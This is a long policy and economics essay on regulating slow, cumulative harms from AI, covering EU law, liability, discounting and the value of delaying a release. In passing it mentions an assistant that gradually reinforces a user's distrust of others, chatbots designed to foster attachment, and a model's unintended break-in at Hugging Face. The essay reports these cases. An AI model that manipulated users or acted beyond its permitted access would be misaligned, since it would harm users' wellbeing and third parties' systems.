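The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on credit. Its definition of a serious incident is much wider than California's definition of catastrophic risk, and includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says this harm can be chronic disease or serious psychological disease, and that the system can cause it indirectly. For example, if a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the provider has to report the injury.

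However, the harm has to come from "an incident or malfunctioning" of the system. The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, such as a misclassification, a drop in accuracy or downtime. The hospital's planning tool had no such deviation. The staff lost practice because it drafted good plans quickly. On this reading, fading skill would remain outside the definition however long regulators waited. Even if a patient came to harm when the tool was down, the report might be about the downtime rather than the lost skill.

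The OECD's definition, which the guidance quotes, suits accumulative harm better because it covers an "event, circumstance or series of events", and a circumstance can last for years without any deviation. The Commission wants its reporting to match the OECD's wherever possible, so it could use this wording in the final guidance, though the guidance can't override the text of the act.

The draft treats uncertainty more carefully. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, and the draft lists signs of this, such as lost records that nobody can reconstruct or a substation that would take years to replace. A company that doesn't know within two days whether the damage is irreversible should still send an initial report. Under Canada's guide for its impact questionnaire, by contrast, an unknown answer gets the lowest score.

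*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It left the definition of a serious incident unchanged but postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty in *Article 73* began to apply on August 2, 2026, as planned, but it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk also apply. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities will have a later deadline to comply.

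The same amendments set a five-year limit on the AI Office's power to penalise the companies whose systems it supervises. The five years run from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it ends. If a company broke the rules once in 2028 and the harm first appeared in 2034, the Office could no longer fine it.

### Where the law does reach cumulative harm

The AI Act also bans some practices outright, and one of these bans covers slow harm. It prohibits systems that distort people's behaviour, through manipulation or by exploiting their vulnerabilities, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Recital 29*, in the act's preamble, explains that this includes "harms that may be accumulated over time" and that the company need not intend the harm.

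This recital is the closest any of these laws comes to covering Li and colleagues' scenario of an assistant that slowly confirms a user's distrust of other people. But a recital only guides how courts read a law and creates no duty by itself, so a regulator would still have to prove manipulation and significant harm. An assistant that answers honestly while its user's skills fade isn't manipulating anyone. The relationship-seeking chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested are a harder case, but a regulator would struggle to use their trial to show significant harm, because it found more attachment and no measurable loss of wellbeing.

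Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether to add new uses to the high-risk list. One is how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, taking into account the technical means available, but none concerns how long a harm takes to appear.

The reversibility criterion will nearly always produce the same answer. The Commission can only add a use that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and under the same article it must never treat an outcome that harms any of these as easily reversible. This is a cautious choice, and it spares regulators an argument about whether a wrongly rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere. It also means that the criterion can't separate a harm that a month's practice would repair from a permanent one. Another criterion is whether a use has already caused harm or significant concern,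 which favours harms that people have noticed. The July 2026 amendments changed neither criterion.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year, even if no single incident or video has caused harm. These risks include serious effects on people's physical and mental wellbeing. Recital 79 suggests judging a possible effect by how many people it could reach, whether it may be irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation.

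In February 2026 the Commission used these rules against addictive design. It preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users, and that it had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night. The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it, but the Commission acted on early signs without waiting for studies that followed teenagers into adulthood. The act covers an AI assistant only if it is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine, so many chatbots with the same design features may not be covered.

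### Suing years later

When no regulator has acted in time, people can still sue, but only before a limitation period ends. If that period started on the day of exposure, it would often end before anyone knew about a slow harm. Many legal systems therefore start it when the injured person discovers the harm, or should have.

Even the discovery rule can fail people who suspect a harm early but can't yet prove it. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the California Supreme Court heard a claim over DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women and that caused cancers and other abnormalities in some of their daughters many years later. Jolly had suspected the drug for years but did not know which company had made the pills her mother took. The court held that the period for suing starts once a person suspects wrongdoing, even if she doesn't yet know the facts or the right defendant, so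 Jolly had sued too late.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) is more generous. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their right to claim also normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, but this limit is 25 years for personal injuries that are slow to emerge. An illness that appears 12 years after release could therefore still lead to a successful claim. The directive covers psychological harm if it is medically recognised. Loneliness, a lost skill or a career that never started would not normally qualify.

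#### Proving the cause

A claimant also has to show that the product can cause such a harm and that it did so in her case. The second is usually harder to show for a diffuse harm. Kirk and colleagues estimate one extra person with signs of dependency for every 23 users, or about 4 in 100. If 25 in every 100 users of relationship-seeking chatbots showed these signs, about 21 of them would have shown them with a more distant chatbot too. The chance that the design made the difference for any one of those 25 would therefore be about one in six.

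Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, all 25 people would lose, although about four of them would be right. The company would pay nothing for a harm that a randomized trial had shown to be real. (The pattern itself is not an injury that a court would compensate, but the same arithmetic applies to depression or any other common condition.)

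Courts have sometimes relaxed these rules. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), another DES case, the California Supreme Court allowed a woman who couldn't identify the manufacturer to sue several manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its market share. This approach would probably be harder to apply to someone who has used four AI assistants in five years. The DES pills were essentially identical, and one of the cancers they caused was otherwise very rare in young women, whereas AI assistants differ from one another and people become lonely or lose skills for many ordinary reasons. Under the EU directive, a court may presume the causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

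The social-media verdicts of March 2026 show that juries can accept that software design caused gradual harm. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million in total. Under California law, the jurors only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, so other problems in her life did not defeat the claim. In New Mexico, where the state sued Meta under consumer protection law, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in civil penalties. A state bringing that kind of claim can focus on what the company did and doesn't have to prove that an app caused each teenager's depression.

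Both kinds of case could serve as models for claims over AI, but they are a poor substitute for early action. The Los Angeles verdict came more than a decade after the woman's childhood use began, and money cannot restore those years. Meta said it would appeal.

#### A defendant that no longer exists

Meta and Google will very likely be able to pay whatever courts finally award, but Character.AI, the companion service whose users Zhang and colleagues followed for a year, may not. Futurism reported in October 2026 that the company, once worth more than $1 billion, had declared bankruptcy after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Character.AI announced that a buyer bid just over $32 million for its platform at an auction in early December. The sale still needs a court's approval.

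Families who have already sued can ask for a share of what is left, alongside the other creditors. A 15-year-old who used the service in 2025 and first falls ill in 2031 is worse off, because bankruptcy courts set a deadline for filing claims and he has nothing to claim yet. Buyers in such auctions also usually take over a business without most of its old debts. The service will keep running, so it may outlast the company that would have been liable for its earlier effects.

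His evidence could also disappear. Character.AI says that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer, and TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. Keeping children's chats from a buyer protects their privacy, but it could destroy the best record of what a child and a chatbot said to each other if nobody else preserves the chats.

American courts faced a similar problem when the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982 with claims from people who would not fall ill for decades. Its reorganisation created a trust to pay them, but the trust later had to cut its payments sharply because so many people applied. It could pay claims at all because asbestos causes recognisable diseases and the company still had a profitable business to fund the trust. Neither is clearly true of a companion app. Klinke and Renn recommended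 funds for delayed damage in general. Such funds should collect money from companies while they are still earning it.

### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but members of Congress had made three major proposals by December 4, 2026. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

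Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so whether it covered slow harm would depend heavily on what the regulator chose to evaluate. The regulator could ask developers about mental health or economic security if it started from the wider list in the EU's code, but borrowing California's definition would leave slow harm out.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Of the three, it is the strongest against fast harms, because it stops a dangerous model before anyone can use it. It comes too early for slow harms, since most evidence of them appears after approval. Approval would help with these if it came with conditions, such as a study of users over the following two years and a set date for the company to reapply.

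The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That fits the break-in at Hugging Face almost exactly, but it fits dependence and fading skill poorly, because the person harmed is usually the user and the model has only done what the user asked. Two other parts of the draft could do more about these slower harms. Government evaluators inside the companies might see how people's use changes over months, if their instructions went beyond testing for dangerous capabilities. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which might give researchers longer to study one model before the next replaced it. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, about seven times as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2.

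## How much a delayed harm should count today

Under the EU's product liability rules, most claims expire ten years after a product goes on the market, so a harm in year nine can count in full and one in year eleven not at all. Economists usually prefer to lower a harm's weight gradually the later it comes. This is called discounting, and the basic formula is:

present value = H / (1 + r)^t

Suppose an AI product will cause 1,000 equal harms 20 years from now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, they count as much as about 554 such harms today, and at 7%, as about 258.

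The legal scholars Sunstein and Rowell (2007) report in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits* that the White House budget office suggested these two rates to American agencies in 2003. In the 1980s it had suggested 10%. If a life is worth $8 million, the 10% rate justifies spending only $581 today to prevent a death in 100 years.

### Why a later harm might count for less

The case for discounting money is simple. Someone who owes $1,000 in 20 years can invest $554 today at 3% and have the full sum when it's due. There are three other reasons to discount harm to people, some stronger than others.

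One reason people give less weight to a delayed harm is impatience. Most people would rather have good things now and bad things later, even if only the timing differs. Economists call this pure time preference.

Another is that people will probably be richer, and an extra $100 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. A standard formula combines this with impatience:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of incomes, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If δ is 1%, η is 1 and incomes grow by 2% a year, the discount rate is 3%. If δ were zero, the discount rate would be 2%, and the 1,000 harms would count as 673.

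Economic growth is a good reason to discount future losses of money, but a doubtful reason to discount future losses of health. Richer people pay more to reduce their risk of dying, so growth can raise the monetary value of preventing a future death. The people harmed may also miss out on that growth, as someone whose career never started probably would.

The last reason is that the harm may never occur. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody finds a cure, the chance that the harm is still coming after 20 years is about 67%. This works much like a discount rate, but an assessor who has already multiplied the harm by its probability would count the same doubt twice by also discounting for it.

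Kwak (2010) points out that investors dislike risk, so they use a higher discount rate when a project's returns could vary widely. If the same method were applied to a policy that will kill roughly 1,000 people, uncertainty about the exact number would make the deaths count for less, whereas a cautious regulator would want them to count for more.

### Arsenic in drinking water

American regulators faced this question with arsenic, which can cause bladder and lung cancer after years of exposure. In January 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the limit in drinking water from 50 micrograms per litre to 10. EPA's *Arsenic in Drinking Water Rule Economic Analysis* (2000) estimated that this would prevent 21 to 30 deaths a year and cost about $206 million a year.

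EPA valued each death avoided at $6.1 million. The figure came mostly from studies of how much extra pay workers want for jobs with a higher risk of a fatal accident. Such accidents kill at once, but arsenic in drinking water may take 20 years to kill someone, so some commenters wanted EPA to allow for the delay.

EPA's main estimate assumed no delay. In 2000, a panel of its advisers had recommended that the main analysis discount for latency, but EPA said there was no sound evidence of how long arsenic cancers take to develop, and addressed latency in a side calculation instead. The table shows the yearly benefit from avoided deaths, in millions of dollars, after a small adjustment for income growth.

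| Assumed delay | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 133–186 | 133–186 |
| **5 years** | 114–160 | 95–132 |
| **10 years** | 99–138 | 67–94 |
| **20 years** | 73–103 | 34–48 |

Discounting at 7% over a 20-year delay removes about three quarters of the benefit. Even without a delay, the benefits EPA could quantify, including fewer non-fatal cancers, came to at most $198 million, slightly less than the cost. EPA also listed benefits it couldn't quantify, such as less skin cancer and heart disease. Burnett and Hahn (2001), in *EPA's Arsenic Rule*, estimated a much larger shortfall, with costs exceeding benefits by about $190 million a year, and advised EPA to wait for better information.

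#### Cessation lag

The new administration postponed the rule and ordered reviews. One of them, the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Arsenic Rule Benefits Analysis* (2001), concluded that EPA had focused on the wrong interval. EPA had asked about latency, the time from the start of exposure to the rise in risk. A regulator who cleans up a water supply needs to know the "cessation lag", the panel's term for how long the risk takes to fall once exposure drops.

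The delay before a harm appears can differ greatly from the delay before stopping its cause starts to help. Lung cancer risk takes about 20 years to rise after people start smoking, but it begins to fall rather quickly after they quit. Anyone who assumed a 20-year wait for the benefits of quitting would greatly underestimate them.

The EPA Science Advisory Board found two mistakes in the arsenic figures. The main estimate assumed a cessation lag of zero, so EPA should have labelled it an upper bound. The side calculation assumed that the rule would prevent no cancers until the full latency period had passed, when the number prevented would actually climb gradually towards a steady level.

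How fast the benefit grows depends on how arsenic causes cancer. Removing arsenic helps soon if it mainly acts late in a cancer's development, but more slowly if it acts early, because many people already carry the damage. The panel cited a study of exposed workers in which the best-fitting model had an average of 4.1 years between the first malignant cell and death from lung cancer. Under that model, most of the benefit would arrive within five years.

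The length of the delay matters more than the discount rate. With a five-year delay, raising the rate from 3% to 7% cuts the benefit's present value by about a sixth. At 7%, lengthening the delay from five years to twenty cuts it by nearly two thirds. People arguing over the right discount rate were therefore partly disagreeing about the length of the delay, a medical fact that researchers could investigate.

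The number of deaths was even less certain. Sunstein's *The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (2001) found that reasonable assumptions could yield estimates from 0 to 112 lives saved and from $0 to $560 million in benefits, and concluded that no decision was obviously right. EPA finished its review in October 2001 and kept the arsenic limit of 10 parts per billion.

Cessation lag, the time a harm takes to fade after exposure ends, matters for AI too. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants became slightly less lonely within two weeks, though many had used them for much longer. If a harm takes two years to build up but fades within weeks, restricting the product helps users quickly, and an assessor who discounts the benefit over two years will undervalue it. But if a lost skill never returns, the restriction helps only people who haven't yet lost it.

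### Living people and later generations

Revesz (1999) argues in *Environmental Regulation, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the Discounting of Human Lives* that a cancer that appears after 20 years and a harm to people not yet born are different problems, though people often treat them as the same. A regulator considering the cancer compares two dates in one person's life. A woman could reasonably prefer to fall ill at 60 rather than at 40, because she gets 20 more healthy years. When the harm falls on future generations, the regulator compares different people, and nobody receives those healthy years in exchange for the illness. Whether to discount is therefore a separate question in each case.

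A latent cancer can count for at least as much as an accident even after discounting. EPA cites Revesz's suggestion that the dread and suffering of cancer might double the value of avoiding a death from it. Doubling the value would more than offset 20 years of discounting at 3% a year, but not at 7%.

Sunstein and Rowell argue that, for people now alive, regulators should discount only money. If regulators ask what people would pay today to avoid a cancer in 20 years, the answers already reflect people's attitude to the delay and should not be discounted again. If regulators instead estimate what people will pay in 20 years, they should discount that future sum. Sunstein and Rowell think duties to later generations need a separate analysis, and that refusing to discount is a poor way to meet those duties because it can lead a government to pass up investments that would have left later generations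 better off. Viscusi (2007), in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, would apply the same method to people now alive and to later generations.

Most of the slow AI harms that researchers have studied fall on people who use AI now, so they belong in the same category as latent cancers. The best guide to how much these harms should count would be what users themselves would accept. But a dosimetrist who doesn't know that a planning tool may erode her skill hasn't accepted that risk, so her enthusiasm for the tool is little evidence of how she values the later loss.

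Heinzerling (2001), in *The Temporal Dimension in Environmental Law*, objects to discounting delayed harms even when the people harmed are already alive. A disease usually starts long before its symptoms, and by the time doctors can detect it, it is too late to prevent. She argues that regulators should therefore treat latency as ending when the disease begins. She adds that a long gap between an action and its consequences makes it much harder to learn by trial and error. She is right about how early regulators have to act, but that doesn't make the date of the suffering irrelevant, since most people would care a good deal whether an illness came in 5 years or in 30.

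### Pure time preference

Philosophers have mostly argued about impatience. Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen hold that the date of a harm has no moral importance by itself, so a genetic deformity in 20 years is as bad as one today. Over long periods, discounting has consequences that few people would defend. Sunstein and Rowell quote an example from Ackerman and Heinzerling in which a 5% discount rate makes a billion deaths in 500 years less serious than one death today.

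Some economists, however, warn that a zero discount rate would demand too much. If there may be endless future generations, a small gain to each outweighs almost any sacrifice now, so every generation would live in poverty for the sake of the next. A critic of discounting can answer that this is a reason to limit what anyone must sacrifice, which a government could do openly without pretending that later people matter less. One could also defend some favouritism towards people close to us in time, much as parents may put their own children first.

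Another argument for discounting future lives is consistency with how costs are treated. Suppose a government discounts costs but not lives, and a $10 million programme would save ten people. If it invests the money for a year at 3%, it can save about 10.3 people instead. The same reasoning applies every year, so the programme never starts. Revesz replies that environmental damage may grow or become irreversible if left alone, so the later programme could save fewer people for the same money.

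For most AI harms, assessors do not need to settle the dispute over pure time preference. A rate of 1% a year lowers the weight of a harm in 20 years by only 18%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people the harm will affect. The rate becomes decisive over centuries, for example when an assessor considers the permanent collapse of institutions.

### Cut-offs

AI assessments are more likely to have a cut-off date than a discount rate. Canada's impact questionnaire, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the EU's code of practice don't require a discount rate. Harm after the cut-off date doesn't count at all, and the date is often unstated. For example, a four-week trial has a cut-off at four weeks, and monitoring that ends when a company retires a model has one at retirement.

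MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks, with a stated cut-off. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)", as MIT FutureTech words it. On average, they put at least a 10% chance on a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths, for 18 of the 24 risks.

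The survey's list of risks includes overreliance on AI and loss of human agency, which could both take a long time to develop. The survey counts only harm up to 2030, so an expert who expects overreliance to do little damage by then and enormous damage by 2040 should rate it as mild. Neither risk is among the five that the experts judged most severe. The short window may be part of the reason, but the survey can't show whether it is. The ranking is therefore a poor basis for deciding that slower risks matter less.

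Compare how much 1,000 harms would count under a discount rate and under a five-year cut-off:

| Harms occur in | At 3% | At 7% | Five-year cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** | 971 | 935 | 1,000 |
| **Year 5** | 863 | 713 | 1,000 |
| **Year 6** | 837 | 666 | 0 |
| **Year 20** | 554 | 258 | 0 |

A cut-off is harsher than a discount rate on harms after its date, because it gives them no weight however large they are. A discount rate would have to exceed 115% a year to reduce a harm in year 6 to less than 1% of its full weight. At 7% a year, a harm in 20 years counts as much as a harm today if it is about four times as large.

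There is still a good case for a cut-off when forecasts fail. Few people in 2020 could have described the AI systems of 2026, and experts asked about 2045 might give estimates that have no basis. If an assessor has no idea whether a release will make life in 2045 better or worse, leaving that year out loses little. The same cut-off should apply to the benefits. A short window also does less damage if someone will repeat the assessment before the window ends, while people can still repair any harm.

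The case for ending an assessment at a fixed date is much weaker when something already under way will carry the harm past that date. Children who are eight now will enter the job market in 2036 with whatever they did or didn't learn at school, even though nobody can forecast what that market will be like. For harms like this, an assessor could write "not assessed after 2030" next to the result so that readers don't assume the later years are safe.

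### What a discount rate cannot settle

Discounting lets assessors compare harms at different dates consistently, once they have chosen a discount rate they can defend. It can also put a single total on a lasting harm. At a discount rate of r, a loss of $100 a year forever has a present value of $100 / r, which is about $3,333 at 3% and $1,429 at 7%. At 7%, a permanent loss therefore counts only as much as about 14 years of the same loss without discounting.

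An assessor needs a source other than the discount factor to know whether a loss is permanent. At 3% a year, the factor for a skill lost in 20 years is 0.554 whether or not practice can restore it.

Irreversibility also weakens the simplest argument for discounting, which is that $554 set aside today will grow to $1,000 in 20 years and can then pay for the harm. Money can make up for an unpaid debt and partly make up for lost wages, but the argument fails for a harm that no amount of money can repair.

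## When delaying a release is worth the cost

A developer can postpone a release decision, and the delay may be worthwhile if the developer learns something in the meantime. Discounting later harms doesn't account for this option because it assumes a single decision made today.

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) explains the value of waiting to learn more before developing land. Suppose planners want to flood a valley for a dam. If they leave the valley alone this year, they can still flood it next year, but once they flood it, they can't get it back. If they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth before they have to decide, leaving it alone has an extra value that they would miss by comparing only the dam's expected costs and benefits. Economists call this value of keeping a choice open quasi-option value. Claude Henry published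 the same idea in 1974, and the OECD credits all three.

Quasi-option value depends on uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn. If any of these is missing, there is nothing to gain by waiting. The value exists even for planners who don't dislike risk and care only about the average result.

The chance to learn by waiting is the most problematic part of the case for delaying an AI release. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. That is reasonable for a valley, which biologists can study before anyone develops it, but researchers can't study how an assistant affects its users' skills until people use it.

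### A worked case

Suppose an AI system produces 10 in value in each of two periods, counting both the benefits to its users and the developer's income. There is a 30% chance that the system is harmful, in which case it does harm worth 50, but only if it is running in period two. The developer wants the best average result, and the periods are short enough to ignore discounting.

If the developer releases the system now and can never withdraw it, the release is worth:

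10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 = 5

If the developer waits one period and learns the truth, it gives up the first 10. It then releases the system only if it is safe:

0.7 × 10 = 7

Waiting is better, with a value of 7, even though the developer gives up half of the possible earnings. Without the learning, waiting would be worth 0, because a release in period two alone would lose 5 on average and the developer would never go ahead. The quasi-option value is the difference, 7. Hanemann (1989) explains in *Information and the concept of option value* that this is distinct from the value of the information to the developer. The developer could have had 5 without waiting, so it should pay at most 2 for a study that reveals the truth.

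Now suppose the developer can release the system at once, learn the truth by the end of period one, and withdraw the system completely if it is harmful:

10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17

Waiting would now lose 10 and gain nothing. But the release is worth 17 only if stopping the system also stops the harm. If use in period one were enough to cause the harm in period two, as can happen with asbestos, withdrawal would not prevent it and the release would be worth 5 again.

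Irreversibility alone doesn't justify a delay. If the chance of harm is below 25%, the developer should release the system immediately, even if the release is permanent and waiting could reveal whether the system is harmful. Between 25% and 40%, the developer should wait if it expects to find out whether the system is harmful, and release if it expects to learn nothing. Above 40%, it shouldn't release the system without learning more.

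### When the wait reveals nothing

Suppose the harm appears only when people use the system. The developer then learns nothing by waiting, so it doesn't release the system and the wait is worth 0. An immediate, permanent release is still worth 5.

A pilot is one way out. The developer releases the system to 10% of its users, who can keep it for good, and learns from them whether it is harmful. The pilot earns 1 in period one. If the system is safe, the developer releases it to everyone, which adds 7 on average. If it is harmful, the developer goes no further, but the pilot users still have it. It earns 1 from them and does harm worth 5, a net loss of 4 that happens 30% of the time:

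1 + 7 − 1.2 = 6.8

This is nearly as good as learning by waiting. If the developer could also withdraw the pilot, it would be worth 8, which is better.

However, a pilot, like any other stage of a release, catches only harms that appear before it ends. If a harm takes longer to appear, the developer learns nothing from the pilot or from waiting. The developer then has no reason to expand the pilot, which earns 1 in period one and loses 0.5 on average in period two.

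| Choice | Worth if the developer learns the truth in period one | Worth if it learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Permanent release** | 5 | 5 |
| **Wait one period** | 7 | 0 |
| **Permanent pilot on 10% of users** | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| **Release that it can fully withdraw** | 17 | 10 |

(In the last row, a developer who has learned nothing does best to withdraw the system anyway, because a second period would lose 5 on average.)

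Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution, but the case for a short delay is weaker when a harm takes a long time to appear. A developer facing a slow, irreversible harm may have good reason not to release the system at all, or to redesign it first, but has little reason to wait one period and then release it unchanged. If the harm in this example were 80 instead of 50, a permanent release would lose 4 on average, and even more if it began in period two.

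Most real tests reveal something but not everything. Suppose the developer waits, tests the system, and releases it if the test finds no harm. If the test finds a real harm half the time, the wait is worth only 1. Waiting beats an immediate release only if the test finds a real harm at least 83% of the time.

A delay can also be worthwhile when the developer learns nothing new from it, if the developer uses the time to make the system safer. In the worked case, the safety work would have to reduce the possible harm from 50 to below about 17 for waiting to be better than releasing immediately.

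### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that society should often adopt AI slowly. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds good reasons to speed up adoption.

#### The case for going slowly

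Acemoglu and Lensman describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a "disaster", such as mass unemployment or disinformation that damages democracy. If it does, every sector still using the new technology suffers losses in proportion to how powerful that technology is, and some sectors can't switch back. For example, they suggest that secondary schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

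In this economy, society learns simply by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, however many sectors use the technology. A sector should adopt it when:

gain this year > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In the numerical example these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5% a year. This small yearly figure leads to a large total loss because the losses never end and they grow as the technology improves. With the slower of the example's two growth rates, the lasting loss in the most dangerous sectors is more than 300 times a year's output.

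The sectors with the least potential for damage should therefore adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as the risk appears to fall. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

A better technology should sometimes spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more powerful technology does more damage if things go wrong. Also, when benefits are growing quickly, most of them lie in the future, so a few years' delay gives up relatively little. These reasons favor delay only where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. In sectors with smaller potential damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

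Private firms adopt too quickly in this economy because they bear only part of the damage. In the worked case, if the developer had to pay for only 20 of the 50 in harm, a permanent release would be worth 14 to it and waiting would still be worth 7, so it would release the system even though waiting is better for society as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved relatively safe.

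The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations and shouldn't guide policy directly. The starting risk of 20%, for instance, is the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, doubled to allow for lesser disasters. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the values are.

#### The case for learning by use

Gans uses a simpler model with two periods, in which a regulator learns about harm only when people use the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in period one equals the level of adoption, so 10% adoption gives a 10% chance and full adoption makes discovery certain.

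When adoption is reversible, the regulator may do best to allow full use at once, even if it expects a loss at first. Gans lets the harm occur in both periods. With that change to the worked case, full use in period one loses 5 on average. By the end of that period, the regulator knows whether the system is harmful and can stop it if so, which makes period two worth 7 on average. The total is 2, compared with 0 for never allowing use. The total stays positive as long as the chance of harm is below one third. Without learning, the regulator should allow use only if the chance is below one fifth.

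If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic regulator, which would allow full use on present evidence, more careful, because it might soon regret a step it can't take back. A pessimistic regulator, which would otherwise refuse, may allow some use in order to learn. With the same numbers, a regulator that puts the chance of harm at 22% does best to allow permanent use by about 44% of users, while one that puts it at 30% should refuse altogether.

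Gans compares each case with a regulator who will learn nothing:

| How the regulator learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **From use** | Go faster | Go slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| **From laboratory tests** | No change | Go slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Under these assumptions, the small 10% pilot in the worked case would be worth 0.5 instead of 6.8. It would have only a 10% chance of revealing a real harm. If it revealed none, the estimated chance of harm would fall from 30% to about 28%, still too high to justify a wider release.

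*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an opinion piece, nevertheless recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in AI development. The two positions are compatible if somebody looks for the harm during the experiments. A researcher who tests a few hundred users before and after a pilot may find a loss of skill that millions of untested users would never report.

#### What they disagree about

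The two papers differ mainly in where they assume knowledge comes from. Both treat the decision-maker as indifferent to risk, and both allow for irreversible adoption. When Gans assumes that regulators learn in the laboratory, he also finds that irreversibility can justify delay. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of use for simplicity. They add that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave the study of experiments in a few sectors to future work.

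Which assumption is better depends on the harm. A developer can test in a laboratory whether an AI model helps a novice make a pathogen, and shouldn't release the model to find out. Gans has the better argument about lost skills, dependence and effects on hiring, which come from how people respond to AI over time. He adds that laboratory tests can identify only a technology's direct effects, and miss what happens once schools, firms and other users have adapted to it.

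Neither model allows for harms that take a long time to appear. Acemoglu and Lensman treat every year without visible harm as evidence of safety, starting with the first, but if a harm takes five years to appear, the first five years provide no evidence about it. In Gans's model, full use reveals any harm by the end of the first period. A wider release can reveal a rare harm sooner because more people have a chance to experience it, but it can't make a harm that takes nine months of use appear in one month. For such slow harms, faster adoption exposes many more people without producing evidence any sooner, so it isn't worthwhile unless most of the damage can be repaired.

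### Precaution and the costs of delay

Governments often defend delay with the precautionary principle. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version gives little guidance on how much to do. Stronger versions block an activity until whoever proposes it shows that it is safe.

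Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because there are risks on every side. A regulator who approves a new drug may harm patients, and one who refuses it may leave other patients to die. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both decisions.

He does defend a narrower version for irreversible harm, under which regulators should be willing to accept some extra loss to keep their options open while they learn more. This turns quasi-option value into a rule for regulators, with the same limit. Before ordering a delay, a regulator should be able to name what it expects to learn during that time. "More about long-term effects" isn't a good answer if nobody will be using the system in the meantime.

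#### Irreversible losses on both sides

Delay can also cause losses that nobody can make good later. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the head of Anthropic recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came just a few years later. (He tells this story in an essay that argues for slowing AI down, so he evidently doesn't think it settles the matter.)

Suppose a hospital tool would prevent 20 deaths a month, and a regulator is considering a three-month delay to look for a hidden flaw. 60 people the tool would have saved would die during the delay. There is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, the tool will kill 1,000 people before anyone stops it. A test that always finds the flaw would save 100 lives on average, so the delay is worth it. A test that finds the flaw only half the time would save 50 on average, fewer than the delay loses. Deaths from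 the delay are as irreversible as deaths from the flaw, so the regulator needs to decide based on how likely the flaw is and how good the test is.

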